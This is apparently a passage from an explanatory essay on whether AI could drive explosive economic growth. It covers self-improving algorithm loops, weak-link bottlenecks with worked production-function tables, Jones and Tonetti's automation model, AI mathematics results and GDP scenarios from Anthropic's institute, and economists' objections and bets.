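Efficiency can therefore seem to improve even when nobody has invented anything. As companies trained larger transformers, each new model was further ahead of an LSTM with the same computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large models that all use the same modern variant of the transformer. The models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

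This makes the test for a self-sustaining loop harder to pass. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold progress a year, but they cite rates based on this work of 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be 0.83 or 0.37, respectively, and each index point would have to add 18 or 42 percent to research effort instead of 15 percent. If better algorithms also raise capability less when computing does not grow, the value of 6.5 is too high as well.

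In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless computing power also grew. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of computing power. With computing power fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further has no effect.

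But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for other kinds, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. Cunningham and colleagues think this search might still make rapid self-improvement possible.

The historical evidence also has limits. Gundlach and colleagues' results for 2023 are long extrapolations, because the largest model they trained in these comparisons had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Their study also ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cite one estimate that this change alone brought a gain equivalent to ten times as much training computing.

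### Faster at algorithms than at other work

For the loop to work, AI needs only the abilities used in AI research. Much of that research gives quick and clear feedback, because researchers can measure whether a new training program reaches the same result in less time. An AI system can try thousands of changes, keep those that work and learn from past attempts. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world can be slower, noisier and more expensive.

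Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. The test covers only narrow capability. If narrow capability has a gain above one, algorithms can improve faster and faster while broad capability falls behind. For example, cheaper training does not supply the data AI lacks for learning other kinds of work, such as records of how an experienced nurse notices that a patient is getting worse.

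Recent measurements fit this pattern. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the capabilities index, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A test of machine-learning skill without external tools showed no clear acceleration, but it had too little early data to rule one out. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled also applies to well-specified tasks.

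The same unevenness could stop the loop within AI research. Suppose training consists of two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises that figure only to 1.98. Some improvements are also limited in themselves, since a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the steps that AI cannot improve account for nearly all the cost.

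In tests by AI companies, current models generally do better at optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours for the same work, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

A narrow acceleration could still spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built only to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. AI could then learn many jobs for which it now has too little data.

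## When unautomated tasks hold growth back

Most of the thresholds for explosive growth so far assume that θ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals one. At that value, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, so an economy with unlimited software could produce unlimited output even with very few electricians. If θ is below one, the shortage of electricians would limit output, and the tasks that people still do may hold growth back no matter how many other tasks machines take over.

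### Two tasks

The constant-elasticity production function allows θ to take any value. With two equally important tasks, done in amounts X₁ and X₂, output is

Y = (½ × X₁^((θ−1)/θ) + ½ × X₂^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

The name refers to θ, which stays the same however much of each task the economy has. As θ approaches one, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas form, here the square root of X₁ × X₂. When θ is ½, all the exponents equal −1, which leaves

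Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

The earlier example of AI training with two equally costly steps follows the same rule. Even if one step becomes free, the other still costs as much as before, so output can at most double. The table shows output when the supply of the first task grows and the supply of the second stays at 1.

| Supply of task 1 | Output if θ = ½ | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
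| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

When θ is below one, the exponent (θ−1)/θ is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as X₁ grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by the second term. Economists call the second task a weak link or bottleneck. Conversable Economist recounts that Kremer named a 1993 model of weak links after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

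When a task becomes more abundant, its price falls. With θ at ½, the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so the first task's share of spending drops from half to only 9 percent once its supply has risen tenfold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find the same pattern in computing. Computers' share of US private business income peaked at about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If θ between computing and everything else were above one, that share should have grown.

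### Unlimited output of some tasks

The same function shows how much an economy would gain if AI made some of its tasks infinitely productive. Let s be those tasks' share of all costs today. Under competition, that share equals their part of the sum inside the brackets. As their output grows without limit, their terms fall to zero and only 1 − s of the sum remains:

(new Y)^((θ−1)/θ) = (1 − s) × (old Y)^((θ−1)/θ)

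Raising both sides to the power θ/(θ−1) gives

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(θ/(1−θ))

When θ is ½, the exponent is one. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 50 percent. When θ is ¾, the exponent is three, and the gains rise to 6 percent for software and 238 percent for cognitive work.

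| Tasks with unlimited output | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = ½ | θ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all costs | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In an essay from summer 2026, Charles Jones puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs and calculates that replacing it would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives that figure when θ is 0.2.

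These gains are low partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the people whom AI replaces stopped working. If all the people and machines it frees could instead move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the output of those tasks would also rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent in the formula would become 1/(1−θ). The gain from unlimited cognitive work at θ = ½ would then be 125 percent instead of 50, and Jones's 19 percent would become 138 percent. Few accountants could work as electricians next year, but over a generation more people could train for that job, so the first formula suits the short run better than the long run.

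### How easily tasks replace one another

In the table, θ looks like the most important number in the debate, but nobody has measured it directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of those studies supports an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because firms can automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

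Other estimates are far higher. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a calculation in which GPT-4o classified about 34 percent of tasks as possible to do remotely. If AI increases the remote workforce a thousandfold, output rises 300-fold when θ is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold when θ is ½. Barnett based this range on the sudden move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. But that move mostly showed that people can do the same task in a different place. A lawyer who meets clients by video is still doing legal work, so the move is weak evidence that more legal work could make up for a shortage of plumbers.

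The fall in computing's share of income points to a θ below one, as do most studies of capital and labour. This evidence does not settle whether θ is closer to 0.2 or to 0.7, and the difference is large. For tasks that make up half of all costs, the gain is 19 percent if θ is 0.2, but output rises fivefold if θ is 0.7. The evidence also all comes from much smaller changes than the ones in the table.

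### Seventy years of automation

The formula describes a single jump, whereas machines have in practice taken over tasks gradually. Jones and Tonetti ask how much of US growth since 1950 came from this process. In their model a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. The switch itself adds nothing to TFP, because a firm makes it at the moment when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, since the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have:

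growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from any other source. In Version 0.4, TFP in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. The baseline was at most −0.1 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, so this difference contributed about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total TFP growth.

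Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, but the other two thirds would have held output back.

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

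The results are very sensitive to this rate. If the true rate were half as high, the baseline could account for as much as 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and the machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points. The accounting would then no longer show that automation drove growth. The 1.7 percent figure may be too high, because the lists contain only tasks that already existed in 1950 and leave out newer work such as repairing computers, much of which people do. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results in Version 0.3, from January 2026.

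The main estimate of automation's share of TFP growth also changed, from essentially all in the January version to 87 percent in the March version. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the summary of a February seminar, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half.

### Three long-run cases

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research uses output, so when machines take over a share of production tasks, they take over the same share of research tasks. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more and more tasks. The rest of the model is the feedback loop from the earlier models, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, and therefore r = 1/3, but with θ = 0.3 instead of 1.

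The long run depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate:

- If machines eventually take over every task, output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model, while the machines themselves keep improving. Growth explodes.
- If people keep some tasks forever (3 percent of them in the simulation), growth speeds up for a while and then falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.
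- If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the outcome depends on whether the gain of the loop is above one.

When machines keep improving at their historical pace, the gain in the third case is 0.95. That is just too low for an explosion, but if the population grows by 1 percent a year, output growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. It would approach that rate extremely slowly. In Version 0.4, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and the paths for the three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In slightly newer figures from slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026, income per person in 2060 is 15 percent higher than it would be with constant growth, compared with 13 percent in the March version and 19 percent in the January version.

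A faster scenario, "Moore's Law everywhere", assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, or 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the slides, annual growth is 4.7 percent in 2020, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. The gain in Version 0.4 is 2.06, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. US growth did not jump to 4.7 percent in 2020, when the simulation starts, so its dates are best read as intervals. Growth would reach 13 percent about 20 years after machines everywhere began to improve at that pace, and income would become infinite after nearly 40.

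Even the fast scenario takes much longer than the six years in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Their model has a θ of one and separate loops for software and chips, where r is high. Jones and Tonetti model a single kind of research with a low r and let automation spread gradually. Weak links therefore explain only part of the difference between the two forecasts.

### Weak links in research

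The loop can also slow down within research itself. Benjamin Jones, who developed the 2017 task model of research with Aghion and Charles Jones, argued in a 2025 paper that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. Jones and Tonetti note that this paper, like theirs, uses the cost shares of automated tasks, but applies them to the production of ideas.

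When applied to research, the infinite-automation formula gives the rise in research effort, R, rather than the rise in output. The table assumes an r of 0.32, so if R rises by some factor, technology eventually rises by that factor to the power 0.32.

| Share of research costs that AI takes over | R if θ = ½ | Technology | R if θ = 0.3 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.3 times | 1.10 times |
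| 90% | 10 times | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.4 times | 7 times | 1.9 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 9 times | 19 times | 2.6 times |

In the earlier example, a thousandfold increase in virtual researchers made technology nine times as advanced. With θ at ½, that result requires AI that can do 99.9 percent of research, measured by cost. If AI could do only 90 percent, no number of virtual researchers could raise R more than tenfold unless human researchers moved to the remaining tasks.

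It is less clear which tasks would remain. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff suggests that this is already becoming less true in AI research. Work with cells, chemicals or patients seems likely to remain a bottleneck for longer, because experiments still have to be physically carried out, however good the reasoning behind them.

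### How fast the human share must shrink

For Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, an explosion with θ below one depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. The case in which displaced people move to other tasks shows what speed that requires. If machines do a share f of the tasks without limit and people spread out over the rest, then

labour input = people × (1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−θ))

With θ at ½, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the labour input. Each remaining task gets twice as many people, and only half as many tasks hold output back. But if f stops rising, the labour input stops rising as well, however much AI labour the economy has. With a constant population, its growth depends entirely on how fast the human share falls:

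growth rate of labour input = rate at which the human share falls / (1 − θ)

When θ was one, growth became explosive once AI did 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, because each 1 percent rise in AI labour then raised the labour input by 0.13 percent. For the labour input to respond as strongly at a lower θ, the human share of tasks must fall by 0.13 × (1 − θ) percent for each 1 percent rise in AI labour. Each time AI labour doubles, AI must therefore take over about 4.4 percent of the remaining human tasks if θ is ½, or about 6 percent if θ is 0.3.

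That is difficult because AI labour is growing quickly. With the stock of AI computing doubling every seven months, AI would have to take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks every year at θ = ½, even if software did not improve. The historical rate is 1.7 percent for private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry, according to ChatGPT's estimates.

The rate would also have to keep rising. If AI took over 7 percent of the remaining tasks every year forever, the labour input would grow by about 14 percent a year, which is very fast but still exponential. In an explosion, AI labour doubles in less and less time, so the human share of tasks has to fall faster and faster and reach zero by the date output becomes infinite. The full requirement is therefore much stronger than the 13 percent threshold, because AI can start the process with a small share of tasks but must eventually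 do all of them.

Automation might keep up without any special effort. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data, and they keep taking over tasks even when θ is below one. This happens because they get better at the next task as quickly as at the tasks they already do. Capital's share of income then rises, because the effect of machines spreading to new tasks outweighs the falling price of what they produce. That share is one of the few parts of the argument economists can observe. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, though automation is one of several possible causes.

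### AI that can do every task

Critics of the weak-link model mostly accept its mathematics but dispute its use of history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' small forecasts and the AI industry's large ones mainly to different views of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. Each past machine did a narrow set of tasks, but AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from that change.

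Bayesian Investor also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low θ, which is 0.2 in a later version of the paper. An approximation in Version 0.4 makes it possible to check this. When the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it,

gain ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − θ)) / initial growth of output

Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year and that growth starts at 3 percent. The table varies the other two inputs.

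| θ | Automation rate of 0.85% a year | 1.7% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

The speed of automation matters at least as much as θ. If automation proceeds at 4 percent a year, the gain is well above one even if θ is only 0.1, but at half the historical rate it stays below one even if θ is 0.5. At the historical rate, a θ of 0.33 instead of 0.3 would push the gain above one. Estimates of both θ and the speed of automation are rough, so the gain of 0.95 is poor evidence that growth will remain finite.

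If even one essential task stays human forever, output can't become infinite and growth eventually slows, however large the gains from automation. But the ceiling on output may be very high. By ChatGPT's estimate, people in private business still do 19 percent of the tasks. Suppose that share fell to 3 percent and machines did everything else without limit. With θ at 0.3, and with people free to move to the remaining tasks, output would be about 18 times as high as today. If the economy took 40 years to get there, it would grow by about 7 percent a year, faster than any rich country has seen.

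For the coming decades, then, the main question is how soon machines can do physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, because the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly and, in this view, robots now mainly need more data, more computing and ordinary engineering.

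The evidence on task length comes from work done on computers, so applying it to wiring and nursing is an extrapolation. Jones gives two examples of how long the last parts of a job can take to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005 but are still spreading more than twenty years later. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Both examples involve systems built for one purpose, however, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can learn the rest of the job as well. Benjamin Jones (2026) also argues, in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers.

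Bayesian Investor's better objection is that growth may not need some human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task goes into a single kind of output, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers limits steel production. In a real economy, robots could build mines, power stations and more robots without kindergarten teachers. Output of those goods could grow explosively while care and teaching stayed scarce and took up a larger share of spending. The weak links in the machine-building industries would then be energy, land and raw materials.

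## From faster invention to faster GDP

In the models so far, a new idea raises A, and so output, as soon as someone has it. Real inventions take longer to raise output. If AI finds a better battery material, a laboratory has to make and test it, a manufacturer has to finance and build a plant, regulators have to approve the battery, and carmakers have to redesign their cars. Drivers then replace their old cars over a decade or more. Most of the gain in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year, comes at the end of this process.

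Such delays matter more when they are part of the feedback loop. If every invention takes ten years to reach the market, doubling the pace of invention has its full effect on GDP ten years later. If research has to wait for the output that pays for it, the delay slows every round. With a gain of 1.1, each round is 10 percent larger than the last, so rounds double in size after about seven. Doubling takes about seven years if a round lasts one year, and about seventy if it lasts ten. AI companies can use better software almost at once, so the software loop could speed up for years before it had much visible effect on GDP.

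### Mathematics in 2026

Discovery in mathematics has already sped up sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers with the help of Claude.

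Almost none of this shows up in GDP, partly because the work cost so little. In October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, about a ten-millionth of annual US GDP.

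National accounts generally value research at what it costs, because most results have no market price. A mathematician who earns $150,000 a year therefore adds $150,000 to GDP whether or not they prove a new theorem, and a proof that takes $500 of computing adds $500. If AI replaced the mathematician, recorded research spending would fall even if the number of theorems rose. OpenAI also gave its proofs away, so they added no sales to GDP.

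A theorem can still raise output later, through the inventions it makes possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. On a list of a trillion numbers, it would save less than a trillionth of the running time, going by the formula alone. But Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could put some of them to practical use.

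*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to further inventions in many industries and the microscope because it helped scientists make discoveries. AI that proves theorems resembles the microscope, whose value came largely from what other people later did with those discoveries.

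Mathematics is also a small part of research. Suppose it accounts for 1 percent of research costs and AI makes its results unlimited. With θ at ½ and r at 0.32, the weak-link formula gives a 1 percent rise in total research effort and eventually a 0.3 percent rise in technology. The 2026 results matter for growth mainly as evidence that AI can do very hard research. That evidence is limited, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it cannot check a drug or a battery.

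### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

In a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues model how the use of AI at work could change US GDP by 2030. Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets anyone change the assumptions.

The calculation uses much the same inputs as Acemoglu's. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the tasks people do and handled 10 percent of the work within those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. They then assume three paths from there and don't assign probabilities to them.

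| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
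| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13 percent higher than without AI, which explains less than half of the 32 percent gain in GDP. Most of the rest comes from investment, because automated work needs chips and data centres in place of employees. The model assumes that investors supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in its return. GDP would be 21 percent higher if they supplied only 1 percent more, and 43 percent higher if they supplied as much as firms wanted at today's return.

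New ideas contribute very little. The share of GDP spent on research rises slowly, at the same rate with or without AI, so AI raises research effort only by raising GDP. With r at about 0.35, the extra research in the extreme scenario would eventually improve technology by about 10 percent, but it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

The model also leaves out the feedback loops that could make growth explode. Better ideas raise people's productivity but do not help AI take over more tasks, and how fast AI improves is an assumption of each scenario. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their innovation effect a likely lower bound. Still, general research could not add much to output by 2030 even if AI helped it directly. Under the same equation, if AI doubled all research effort at the start of 2027, this would raise output per worker by only about 4 percent over the next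 three years.

In this model, growth of 15 percent could not last because AI can take over only cognitive work, which is 62 percent of what people do. Growth would fall back once AI had spread through that work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

The extreme scenario also requires very fast adoption, with the share of work done with AI rising 21-fold in three and a half years. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Only 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, although those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

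Anthropic has a commercial interest in forecasts that make AI look important. But the weak innovation effect and the absence of robots both lower projected growth. The public's expectations are also close to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. Forty percent of them said AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery.

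### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas use a baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth, which they do not present as a forecast. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year, and would be a hundred times as large after 30 years.

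In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy existing technology, so their growth is weak evidence about the speed of invention. But it does show that an economy can build factories, retrain workers and change what it buys quickly enough for double-digit growth.

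Benjamin Moll has also bet on the outcome. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will. Those odds are fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The fast-growth side may believe the chance is higher, since they would collect their winnings in a much richer economy, where an extra dollar would be worth less to them. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would narrowly win the bet for that side. Its 15.4 percent growth is continuously compounded, which equals annual growth of about 16 percent per person.

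Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once.

**Fast automation across the whole economy.** The models' results conflict with Moll and Imas's view more on how broad automation must be than on how fast it must happen. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Korinek and colleagues also get double-digit growth with AI doing 30 percent of people's tasks, all of them cognitive. Neither result shows that AI will spread that quickly, and a starting point of 1.4 percent supports Moll and Imas's doubts.

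**Buyers for the output and firms willing to invest.** In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. The extra spending would therefore have to come from the owners of capital, or from firms building more capacity. Korinek and colleagues don't model the possibility that layoffs reduce demand, so their results can't show whether weak demand would limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu find that long delays between investing and getting new capacity only slightly reduce the growth their model predicts, but this finding doesn't cover firms that decide not to build because they see no customers.

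**No cyberattacks that destroy economic value.** An attack that cost 5 percent of a year's output would reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent for one year. The damage would have to grow every year to keep growth down, because repairing it would raise growth again. Both the bet and Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth measure output against its previous peak, so a recovery from a disaster would not count.

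A short period of double-digit growth does not require explosive technology growth from automated research. Korinek and colleagues get 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from new ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 percent from cheap AI workers with no technological progress. But both models assume that AI is already good enough to do the work, and getting it to that point may require automated AI research. Moll and Imas have a stronger case that explosive technology growth is needed if fast growth has to continue after AI has taken over the tasks it can do.

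The remaining assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.

### Spending moves to what stays scarce

Growth in real GDP is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. A product that becomes abundant and cheap can therefore lose its influence on GDP just as its output starts to grow rapidly.

Take an economy that spends half its income on goods whose output grows by 30 percent a year and half on services that grow by 1 percent. GDP at first grows by 15.5 percent. What happens next depends on θ between the two:

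| Years | Share of spending on fast-growing goods if θ = ½ | GDP growth if θ = ½ | GDP growth if θ = 1 | GDP growth if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 6.5% | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.5% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 15.5% | 28.5% |

With θ at ½, growth averages 7.4 percent over the first ten years and then falls back almost to the growth rate of services. It would fall more slowly if workers moved into services and raised output there.

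Services might stay scarce because people want a person to provide them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this objection may not take seriously enough what AI would be like if it could do nearly any job. That is a good reply for tax advice, since most clients care only about the result, but not for a live concert or a priest's visit, where the human being is part of what people want.

The effect of this category on GDP growth depends mostly on its size. Suppose people initially spent only 20 percent of their income on human-made services, and everything else grew by 30 percent a year. With θ still at ½, GDP growth would average 15 percent over ten years but slow to about 6 percent by the end. A preference for human-made services could therefore still allow a boom, then bring it to an end.

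Physical inputs raise a similar problem. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who cite land, energy or physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. If natural resources receive 5 percent of income, their supply is fixed and everything else grows by 30 percent a year, then with θ at ½, output would be roughly ten times as large after ten years and would still be growing by about 15 percent a year.

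If θ were 0.2, however, output could never grow to much more than twice its starting level. A value this low is most plausible over a few years, because data centres need electricity and new power stations take time to build. Over decades, firms can find substitutes. Erdil and Besiroglu are not highly confident in explosive growth, partly because land, energy and capital cannot expand quickly.

### What regulation can stop

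Governments could slow growth by restricting the development or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that preventing explosive growth this way would generally take lasting cooperation among countries, and perhaps control over many separate developers. Countries would have strong incentives to stop cooperating, and better chips and algorithms keep making it cheaper to train AI.

Growth in a few permissive countries could raise the world average. If a country with 5 percent of world output grew by 40 percent a year while all the others grew by 3 percent, world growth would start at about 5 percent and pass 30 percent after 13 years. This assumes that the country could still get the materials it needed.

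This reply is weaker when applied to a single country. The United States can require drug trials, building permits or a licensed doctor's signature without a treaty, and those rules can hold back its GDP whatever other countries do. So regulation is a better reason to expect Moll to win a bet about US growth by 2033 than to rule out explosive world growth this century. A rule that only adds a fixed delay, such as a drug trial of a set length, would postpone much of the gain without reducing it.

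All these calculations extend economic models far beyond the conditions they were built for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls Erdil and Besiroglu's paper useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite this extrapolation as a reason for caution.

### Signs of an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. If machines can easily replace workers, cheaper computing should lead firms to use much more of it. Capital would then receive a growing share of income, and growth would accelerate as that share approached 100 percent. Each of these changes should show up in economic statistics before growth explodes.

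Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly. Extrapolating these trends put any acceleration in growth at about the end of this century or later. The data predate the spread of generative AI, but economists can update the main tests from national accounts.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Later evidence | Extreme scenario for 2030 |
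|---|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | No | Little effect from AI so far | TFP grows by 7.3% a year |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, slowly | 42% in US private business in 2023 | Rises from 40% to 55% |
| Capital growing faster than output | No | Data-centre investment has surged | Rises from 3.5 to 4.1 years of output |
| More spending on information technology | No | Computers' share of income below its dot-com peak | Not modelled |

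In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found little effect of AI on national productivity. They attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects, because it is spreading widely, improving steadily and leading to related inventions.

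GDP is a less reliable sign than productivity, because building AI adds to GDP before anyone uses it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported, and imports are subtracted from GDP, which offsets the amount counted as investment. Including the extra spending that came from higher share prices raises the estimate to 0.6 percent.

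The US economy was already near full employment, so some of the new demand pushed up interest rates and held back other investment, such as housing. Jason Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

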